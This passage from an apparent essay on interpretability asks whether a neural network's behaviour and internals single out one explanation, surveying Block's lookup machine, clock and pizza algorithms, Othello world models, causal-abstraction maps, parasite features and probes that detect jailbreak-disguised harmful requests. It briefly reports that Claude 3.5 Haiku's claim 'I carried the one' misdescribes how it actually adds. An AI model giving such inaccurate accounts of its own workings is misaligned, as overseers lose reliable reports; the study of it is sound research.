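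The mimic may also be implausible. Anderson called his argument an existence proof and allowed that simplicity and efficiency could count against some mimics. For example, if people compared pictures faster than sentences, a theory with a single kind of representation might have to assume that the mind deliberately slows its processing of sentences. He thought such evidence might show that the mind uses two kinds of representation, but not what either is like. He said that opening the brain and watching it work on pictures or statements would settle the matter, but he doubted that anyone would get such direct evidence. Researchers can inspect a neural network's activations directly, but they still have to decide which ones would count as a picture.

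### A machine that only looks things up

Anderson's rival theories involve comparable amounts of processing, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that does almost none. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

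For an hour, this machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, so varying the inputs would not expose it. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out some methods, such as looking up every reply, but does not require a particular one. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently.

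The example depends on the time limit, though programmers could in principle make a longer list for any longer test. It shows that sensible behaviour over a fixed period does not logically guarantee any reasoning inside the machine. It gives little reason to suspect that a real chatbot works this way, because nothing could store the list. Even the possible ten-token prompts would far outnumber GPT-J's six billion weights.

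A model could plausibly solve a small task with a lookup table. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a model with billions of weights has room for all the answers. Researchers usually test for memorisation by keeping some sums out of the training data and checking whether the model gets them right. If it does, it has not simply stored those answers, but the test does not show which method it used.

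### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two methods in small networks trained on the same task, modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, except that their count wrapped round at 59 instead of 12.

Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. If $p$ is the number at which the count wraps round, the network represents $a$ as the point

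$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where the whole number $k$ sets the spacing. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees.

The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. Ten is at 300 degrees and three is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network does not have the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, so it has to multiply these together:

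$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine, and attention can do the multiplication. Researchers had earlier found this wave-based method in a small transformer.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint between 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, 0.97 of the way out, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 is equally far out on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, but no multiplication of the inputs.

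The pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of different pairs of opposite numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

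As with ordinary sums, a list of right answers cannot show which method a network uses. But a network also gives a score, or logit, to every possible answer $c$. For one circle, the two algorithms imply these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The clock's score and the pizza's score are both highest for the right answer. The clock's score for that answer is always 1. The pizza's is lower when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, so it is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3.

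Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called *distance irrelevance*. They calculate how much a network's scores for the right answers vary among input pairs with the same $a - b$, average this over all values of $a - b$, and divide by the variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means that $a - b$ accounts for nearly all the variation, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means that it accounts for very little. A standard transformer scored 0.85. A version with fixed attention, which it could not use to multiply, scored 0.17.

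Another measure requires access to the network's weights. The researchers nudged the internal representation of each input and compared the effects on the scores. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two representations, so nudging either one should have the same effect, while in the clock algorithm the effects generally differ. The similarity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the standard one. The researchers also removed all but one circle from each network's representation of the numbers. The fixed-attention network then failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

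In this case, the scores distinguish the algorithms but the final answers do not. People often cite it to show that behaviour cannot reveal a mechanism, but the scores are outputs too, so it shows only that the final answers are not enough. A user who can see all the scores can tell the algorithms apart without looking inside, while a user who can see only the answers cannot.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) questions whether clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. It compares both to an old way of identifying a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. The paper argues that each group of neurons in these networks similarly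 picks out a set of possible answers, though only approximately, and the network combines the groups to find the answer they share.

They tested this on many more networks than earlier studies had, and the number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$, as they had predicted. Their theorem assumes that each neuron responds in a simple wave pattern, an assumption they also checked. Only the clock multiplies the sines and cosines of its inputs, but if they are right, both the clock and the pizza combine several approximate remainders. Someone who wants only that level of detail does not need to tell the two apart.

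### When outputs correct a finding from inside

Researchers can also read too much into evidence from inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to propose legal moves. Classifiers trained to read the contents of each square from the model's activations were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the proposed moves changed to suit the new position, so the model seemed to keep track of the board.

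In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that a model tracks the board, using only its outputs. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should accept some continuation after one list that it rejects after the other. Testing only the next move can miss this difference, because different positions can allow the same next moves and diverge later.

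An Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed these tests almost perfectly. One trained on championship games did badly, although it usually proposed legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. These models nearly always proposed legal turns, and a classifier could usually read the current junction from their activations, but none of them passed all the tests. The one trained on random routes did best, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its outputs contained streets that do not exist. Models trained on efficient routes often failed when a detour forced them off their chosen path.

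So a classifier can find a location in the activations of a model whose outputs do not fit any coherent map. The behavioural tests were better evidence here because they checked many journeys against each other. But they show only that the successful Othello model behaves as if it stores a board. The evidence that it actually stores one still comes from its activations.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models generalise after a little further training on a new task. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' movements well. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that fitted them best changed with the set of solar systems examined. Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.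 The models had predicted the next step well without needing the more general knowledge that an observer might have inferred from their predictions. However, further training changes a model's weights, so this is weaker evidence about the mechanism the model used before.

### How far more tests can narrow the candidates

Each successful behavioural test in these cases began with candidate mechanisms that made different predictions. Zhong and colleagues knew what the clock and pizza algorithms implied about the scores, and Vafa and colleagues knew which sequences a model with a true map would accept. Williams and colleagues contrast this search for behavioural "signatures" with measuring how often a model succeeds.

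Mistakes can help show which algorithm a network uses, even if an observer sees only the final answers. An imperfect network that uses the pizza algorithm should make more mistakes when its inputs are nearly opposite on the circle, and the clock algorithm gives no reason to expect this pattern. But a network with enough circles may make no mistakes, and then its answers don't help distinguish the two algorithms. Qwen3-4B's carrying errors were informative partly because the model was not very good at long sums.

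Unusual inputs can help too, as the detours did with the taxi models. A tester is most likely to think of the right ones if she already suspects a particular mechanism.

The list of candidate mechanisms may also be incomplete. Before 2023, a researcher who knew about memorisation and the clock algorithm could have tested a network on sums it had not seen in training, found that it got them right and concluded that it used the clock algorithm. Her test would have correctly ruled out memorisation, but her conclusion could still have been false, because the network might have used the pizza algorithm, which nobody had yet described.

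Testing without a list of candidates can at least limit how often an explanation is likely to fail. If a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from those that a model will meet in use, and the explanation predicts every output, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 such inputs. That may be enough for a user, but the result doesn't extend to other kinds of input, and an explanation could easily pass while missing behaviour that appears only after one rare phrase. The test also can't show which of several equally accurate explanations describes the mechanism.

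### If the difference never shows

A predictivist can accept all this and reply that a difference between mechanisms does not matter if it never shows in behaviour. The philosopher Michael Dummett held a similar view about language. In a passage Block quotes, he says that if a Martian or a robot behaved as a speaker does, we could credit it with knowing what the words mean, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. Anderson also thought the distinction between two theories became almost meaningless when their steps matched, and he recommended that psychologists find one theory that fits the evidence without trying to rule out its equivalents.

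This is reasonable for the two calculators. Someone doing her accounts loses nothing by not knowing that hers works in binary. It is reasonable even for some decisions about fairness. If two risk models gave matching scores for every possible defendant, including those described in files a critic had edited, no defendant would have grounds to prefer one model to the other.

The reply is less convincing when someone can change the system or the conditions it works in. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who saw only one game might think Jones a genius, but if the other grandmaster went home, Jones would have no idea what to play. Likewise, removing all but one circle affects a clock network and a pizza network differently.

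A predictivist could require explanations to predict the effects of such changes, but this would commit her to the interventionist view. If she considers only the unaltered model's outputs, she may be right that differences which never appear there don't matter to users. But testers have seen only a tiny share of the inputs that people might give the model. To be confident that two mechanisms will keep producing the same outputs, testers need a reason beyond past agreement, such as knowledge of how each mechanism works.

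## Do internal tests single out one explanation?

Internal tests have so far not solved the problem of underdetermination that arises when researchers see only outputs, even though those who study neural networks have plenty of the direct evidence that Anderson thought psychologists would never get from the brain. When researchers have counted the explanations that pass a given internal test, they have usually found more than one, and sometimes thousands.

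Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out what they are by measuring the total more precisely. She needs a different kind of measurement. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a stated set of criteria.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

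In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

They sort existing methods into two strategies. In *where-then-what*, researchers look for a circuit that can do the task alone, and then work out what its parts compute. Wang and colleagues' circuit for "Mary" is an example. In *what-then-where*, researchers start with an algorithm, look for activations that behave like its variables, and score a match by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

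The main test case was XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another checks for the patterns "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", and outputs 1 if either appears. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then asked which method it used and where in the network.

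The team first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 sub-networks that still gave every answer correctly. They then listed what each neuron in these circuits might be computing. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 1.5. The team kept a reading of a neuron if it was consistent with the readings of the neurons feeding into that neuron and led to the right output. This left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

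When they started with algorithms, they tested only two of the 56 formulas for XOR their rules allowed. They found 159 ways to match the steps of these formulas to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the circuit route and 8 by the algorithm route. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations, but the circuit counts are underestimates because the team had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

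Adding tasks had the opposite effect. In networks of a fixed size, the number of explanations fell as the team increased the number of logical operations trained at once from one to four, then showed no clear change. A network trained on more tasks probably has less spare capacity to fit competing explanations. Language models perform many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they also have vastly more parts, and nobody can count every explanation for one. In a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

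These totals somewhat overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only about which neurons carry it out. But a network can compute the same thing twice. If two neurons both compute OR, an explanation that names one and an explanation that names the other can both be true. The circuit test also accepts circuits with idle parts, because it checks only whether a circuit can do the task alone.

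*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates, distinguishes two reasons why internal tests may not single out one explanation. *Underspecification* means that there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. *Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. A full explanation of an overdetermined network has to mention all of these mechanisms, and a researcher who finds one of them is wrong only if she calls it *the* mechanism. GPT-2 small comes close to this case, because its backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions.

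### A map that can match anything

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple links between neurons and logical values. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the alignment map between activations and variables can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that for any algorithm and any network there is then a map under which the two respond alike to every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

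1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

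None of these is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how a map can create a match. The task is to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. A network could compute whether the left pair is equal, and separately compute the final answer directly from all four inputs, without ever computing whether the right pair is equal. A researcher who believes that it does compute this can define "the right value" as whether the left value agrees with the final answer. This definition gives the correct value on every input, because the answer is true exactly when left and right agree.

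She then runs a swap on a base input where the left pair is equal and the right pair is unequal, so the answer is false. She changes the left value to "unequal" and keeps the right value. Her map has to translate these two values into the quantities the network holds, which are the left value and the answer. Both values are now "unequal", so the map sets the answer to true. The network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts, but the comparison happened in the map, not in the network.

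The theorem extends this trick to every algorithm. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small neural networks that can run in reverse. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on the indirect object task, in which a model has to supply "Mary". Their algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learn the task, and before training none of the four can do it, because their weights are random. Yet the maps reached an IIA of 100% on random models of every size. The theorem does not cover these cases, because a model that has learned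 nothing does not satisfy the fifth assumption, but the experiment suggests that a map can supply even the ability to do the task.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but building one may require complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting. On the equality task, their maps could not match the network to an algorithm that stores the identity of the first input. IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were not powerful enough. A map for the indirect object task also failed on names that were not in its training data, although a map that captured how the model tracks the order of names should work for any names. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on held-out sentences would not have exposed the problem.

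### Stones that compute

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers have met this difficulty before. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements any finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. For example, a machine might go through the states A, B, A. A stone also changes slightly from moment to moment, as it warms up or loses a few grains. If its conditions at three successive moments are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, we can define "A" as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and "B" as "$s_2$". The stone has then gone through A, B, A as well, and by the same method we could describe it as running a word processor.

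David Chalmers replied that this standard is too weak. A machine's rules also cover what it would do in states it never entered, but Putnam's labels do not cover those states. Chalmers also required the parts of a computation to match parts of the physical system, with the same causal relations between them. The stone has no part that represents the ones digit and affects another part that represents the carry.

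Interchange interventions test what a network would do if a value were different, but Sutter and colleagues show that this is not enough to meet this demand. Their maps can mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing the mixture into "parts", so requiring matching parts excludes very little. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that if maps are unrestricted, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm that fits inside it. They are even willing to keep this as a minimal definition of implementation, because such a map gives a researcher perfect control over the network with respect to every question the algorithm answers.

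However, they deny that every true statement about implementation explains something. People usually want to know what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs, after more training, or on a task that isn't precisely defined, rather than just understand one behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has a general internal value for "same or different", she should also be able to judge arrows that point up and down. A map made to fit shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this unless it picks out something the child's mind uses.

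This reply is sensible about what makes an explanation worth having. They also play down the threat by noting that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the maps in practice, but that was true only of the algorithm that stores the first input. The reply's drawback is that, on the minimal definition, Claude 3.5 Haiku probably does implement the schoolbook method of adding, carry included, and the only objection to "I carried the one" is that it would not generalise well. A mechanist would call that explanation false, but she can do so only if she has a reason to rule out the maps that make it true.

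### Illusions in simple maps

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which form each new coordinate as a weighted sum of activations. Most research on causal abstraction already uses the simplest kind, rotations, which turn the space of activations without stretching it. Linear maps gave much more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. On the 410-million-weight Pythia model, their IIA rose as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but admit they cannot formally justify the preference. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

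Requiring linear maps may also rule out true explanations. If language models store numbers on a helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded, some of the information about a number lies on circles, and a search for straight lines alone could miss it. Researchers therefore have to choose between maps that may be too simple to find the mechanism and maps flexible enough to match the model to any proposed mechanism. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

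Linear maps can also indicate mechanisms that do not exist. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion, which involves two directions, each a weighted sum of activations. Suppose a network holds a number $g$ that is 1 for additions with a carry and −1 for additions without one, but no later part of the network uses $g$. The network also holds a number $s$, which is normally 0. Lowering $s$ to −1 reduces the network's answer by ten.

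A researcher now uses a map with the coordinates $g + s$ and $g - s$, and thinks that the sum represents the carry. On a base input with a carry, $g = 1$ and $s = 0$, so both coordinates are 1. On a source input without a carry, the sum is −1. She changes the sum to −1 in the base run and leaves the difference at 1, which makes $g = 0$ and $s = -1$. The answer drops by ten, as it would if the network had lost its carry. But $g$ never affects $s$ in an ordinary run, and the two changed together here only because the map combines them.

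Makelov and colleagues argued that such an intervention misrepresents the network because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction the network uses may overlap with directions that have no effect on later parts, so an intervention can involve such a direction without being wrong. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group also argued that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. They think the dispute goes away once each side states its goal. That is right about people who want control, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the network carries, because the network in the example above does not carry, no matter how well the swap works.

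*Parasite Features* examines the same problem without relying on directions that the network ignores completely. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs. To show how easily this happens, the researchers invented a rule of grammar under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they found a linear map for Pythia-1b under which swapping the subject's gender shifted the model towards the verb form the rule requires.

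The other main case from Sutter, Yao and colleagues, which is less absurd, concerns the carry in two-digit addition. A published benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable inside Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations had failed to find it. They used an only slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, and it worked well. A successful swap copies the carry value from 18 + 11, which is zero, into 27 + 64, and the model answers 81 instead of 91.

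The team then deleted those two coordinates from the model's activations. If Llama stored the carry there, this should have caused errors in its sums. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, so the small drop does not rule out that the carry was stored there. But the team could also link the direction that detects a carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than ten, although a carry should add exactly ten.

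A high score on swaps is therefore poor evidence that Llama has a carry, even with a nearly minimal map, though none of this proves that it lacks one. The team suggests also moving activations around in the two-coordinate space to see where the model's output changes. For an ordinary feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, each input's activations already lie in the region that produces its own output. For the parasite carry, inputs with and without a carry were clearly separated, but along a direction at right angles to the one that changed the answer. A researcher who reports only the percentage of successful swaps would miss this.

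### What a second analyst would report

Underdetermination would matter less if researchers who followed the same procedure tended to reach the same explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) credits Miller, Chughtai and Saunders with an early warning in 2024. They found that seemingly trivial changes in how researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablation could alter the score a great deal, so a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

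Mahale varied seven such choices together, including the method for finding a circuit, the way of disabling everything else, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to supply the indirect object. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the chosen threshold. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement specified the part of the network responsible (early, middle or late layers) and the number of components involved.

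Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with about 89% if all nine observed statements had been equally common. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is spread over many components in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is located in a few components of the late layers.

The circuits themselves overlapped very little. Mahale measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

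$$J = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}$$

The median overlap between two circuits was about 4%, which is the overlap between two circuits of 200 connections each that have 15 in common (15/385). Once Mahale allowed for how often each circuit was right, whether one circuit got a prompt right was almost no guide to whether another did. This suggests that the circuits were not different groups of parts doing the same job.

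Part of the disagreement in the headline figure is about how many components a circuit has, which depends on the threshold the analyst sets. When Mahale dropped the number of components from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still a lot for a choice between early, middle and late. Many of the circuits were also poor. Accuracy on the task ranged from about 51% to 95%, rising with size, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. A careful analyst would have discarded some of these, but the statements differed for more than half of the pairs even among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections.

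Fixing a single choice for everyone did not eliminate the disagreement. Standardising the measure of success helped most, reducing the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing any other choice reduced it by about three points at most.

The method did find something real, because when circuit size was held fixed, circuits found by the software led to different statements 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without that control, the random circuits looked more consistent, but only because large random circuits touch every component and so all receive the same description. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on another model but not yet run it. It is best read as evidence that this kind of analysis can be unstable in the case researchers have studied most.

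### What would narrow the field

Scientists in other fields often face several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Simplicity is one of the *explanatory virtues*, which are qualities other than fit that make one theory better than another. Explaining many things at once is another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed using these virtues to judge explanations of neural networks. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simplicity might lead to the truth here because learning systems seem to favour solutions with short descriptions, so a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one the network learned.

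But many explanations can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron, and report that preferring smaller circuits did not single one out in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two minimal explanations that are mirror images, so no rule that treats them alike could choose between them. A network may also have learned something messy, and preferring simplicity would then favour a false explanation.

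Researchers could instead prefer simple alignment maps. In the Pythia experiments, maps needed eight layers to get near-perfect scores throughout training, but only one or two for the fully trained model. This suggests that training puts the relevant information into a form that is easier to read. But it is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers never settled the same question about classifiers that read information from activations, where a powerful classifier may learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the model.

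Another remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. With thousands of regions to test, a few will seem to respond by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing about films or language. A classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance.

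A random network therefore makes a good baseline. If a method scores 100% on both a trained and an untrained Pythia model, the score is no evidence that training created the mechanism. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a trained network would beat them all by chance less than 5% of the time. Researchers can also scramble only some of the layers, or use a half-trained copy, to find out which layers or stage of training a result depends on.

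This remedy is worth adopting everywhere, but it rules out only some false explanations. The parasite carry would probably pass, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes its answers to sums by ten. Mahale's circuits outperformed random ones of the same size but were still inconsistent with each other. A comparison with random networks can show that an explanation fits better than chance, but several rival explanations may also fit better than chance.

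*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also wants researchers to say exactly what they are trying to estimate. They should state which questions about the network $C$ an explanation has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a question $q$, let $q(C)$ be the network's true answer and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ implies. If $D$ measures the distance between the two, and $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up, the average error of the explanation is

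$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(C),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest average error. IIA fits this scheme. Each question is about what the network outputs after a swap, a wrong answer has an error of 1 and a right answer has an error of 0, and IIA is one minus the average error.

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can narrow them down in two ways. They can run more kinds of test, such as deletions as well as swaps, which is how Sutter, Yao and colleagues cast doubt on the carry in Llama. Or they can allow fewer explanations, for instance by permitting only linear maps, but they should report that restriction as an assumption. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them, not just the one their software found first.

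Some members of that set may differ only in notation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a given causal abstraction. This could help researchers discount differences that do not matter. However, the theory starts from an already established abstraction, so researchers cannot use it to determine whether they have the right one.

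*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic stance that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but it does not ask mechanists to give up the idea that a network runs one particular algorithm. It points out that people who hold that idea need identifiability most, because they claim to have found the algorithm the network runs, not just one that fits.

A researcher often doesn't need to single out one explanation. To reject Haiku's explanation, "I carried the one", Lindsey and colleagues needed only results that the schoolbook method of addition would not produce. They did not have to show that parallel paths were the only possible account of how Haiku adds. But even this argument requires a limit on what counts as a carry. If any map from Haiku's internal states to the steps of the schoolbook method were allowed, someone could always find a carry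 afterwards. People who defend an explanation should therefore commit to a map, or at least to a narrow class of maps, before they see the intervention results.

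## Does information from inside the model improve predictions?

Someone who knows what causes a model's behaviour should predict it better than someone who doesn't. Researchers can therefore judge information from inside a model by how much it improves on predictions made from the model's input and output text alone, even when several explanations pass the same internal tests. Tools that read a model's activations have sometimes helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had planted. In a 2026 test on behaviours that nobody had planted, three such tools did not help.

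### Describing neurons one at a time

An early version of this approach predicted activations instead of outputs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description, such as "days of the week", of what activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on some passages of text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people.

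Even descriptions with high scores were often inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing words that fitted each description, and searched a large body of text for other passages that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the words that fitted its description, and 50% of what it responded to fitted the description. The neuron described as "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

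The scores were too high because GPT-4 calculated each one from only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the ten passages will rarely include "2001", so the description will probably get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the descriptions pointed to neurons that affect the model's output. For example, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace a neuron's value with the one saved from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron holds the year, the model should now answer 2001. They found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring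 descriptions of a concept had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect.

This shows that the descriptions were a poor guide for changing the model's behaviour. The network contained neurons that affected the answers, but the descriptions did little to help researchers find them. The descriptions may still have been true, since they covered only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next.

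### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons are so hard to label. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost much of its enthusiasm for them after a project described in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). The team tried to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks.

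They compared two kinds of classifier. One was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the network. The other used only one or a few autoencoder features. The team predicted that features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, reasoning that a classifier with so few inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

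The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues report that a classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information.

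The features did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods for finding such patterns.

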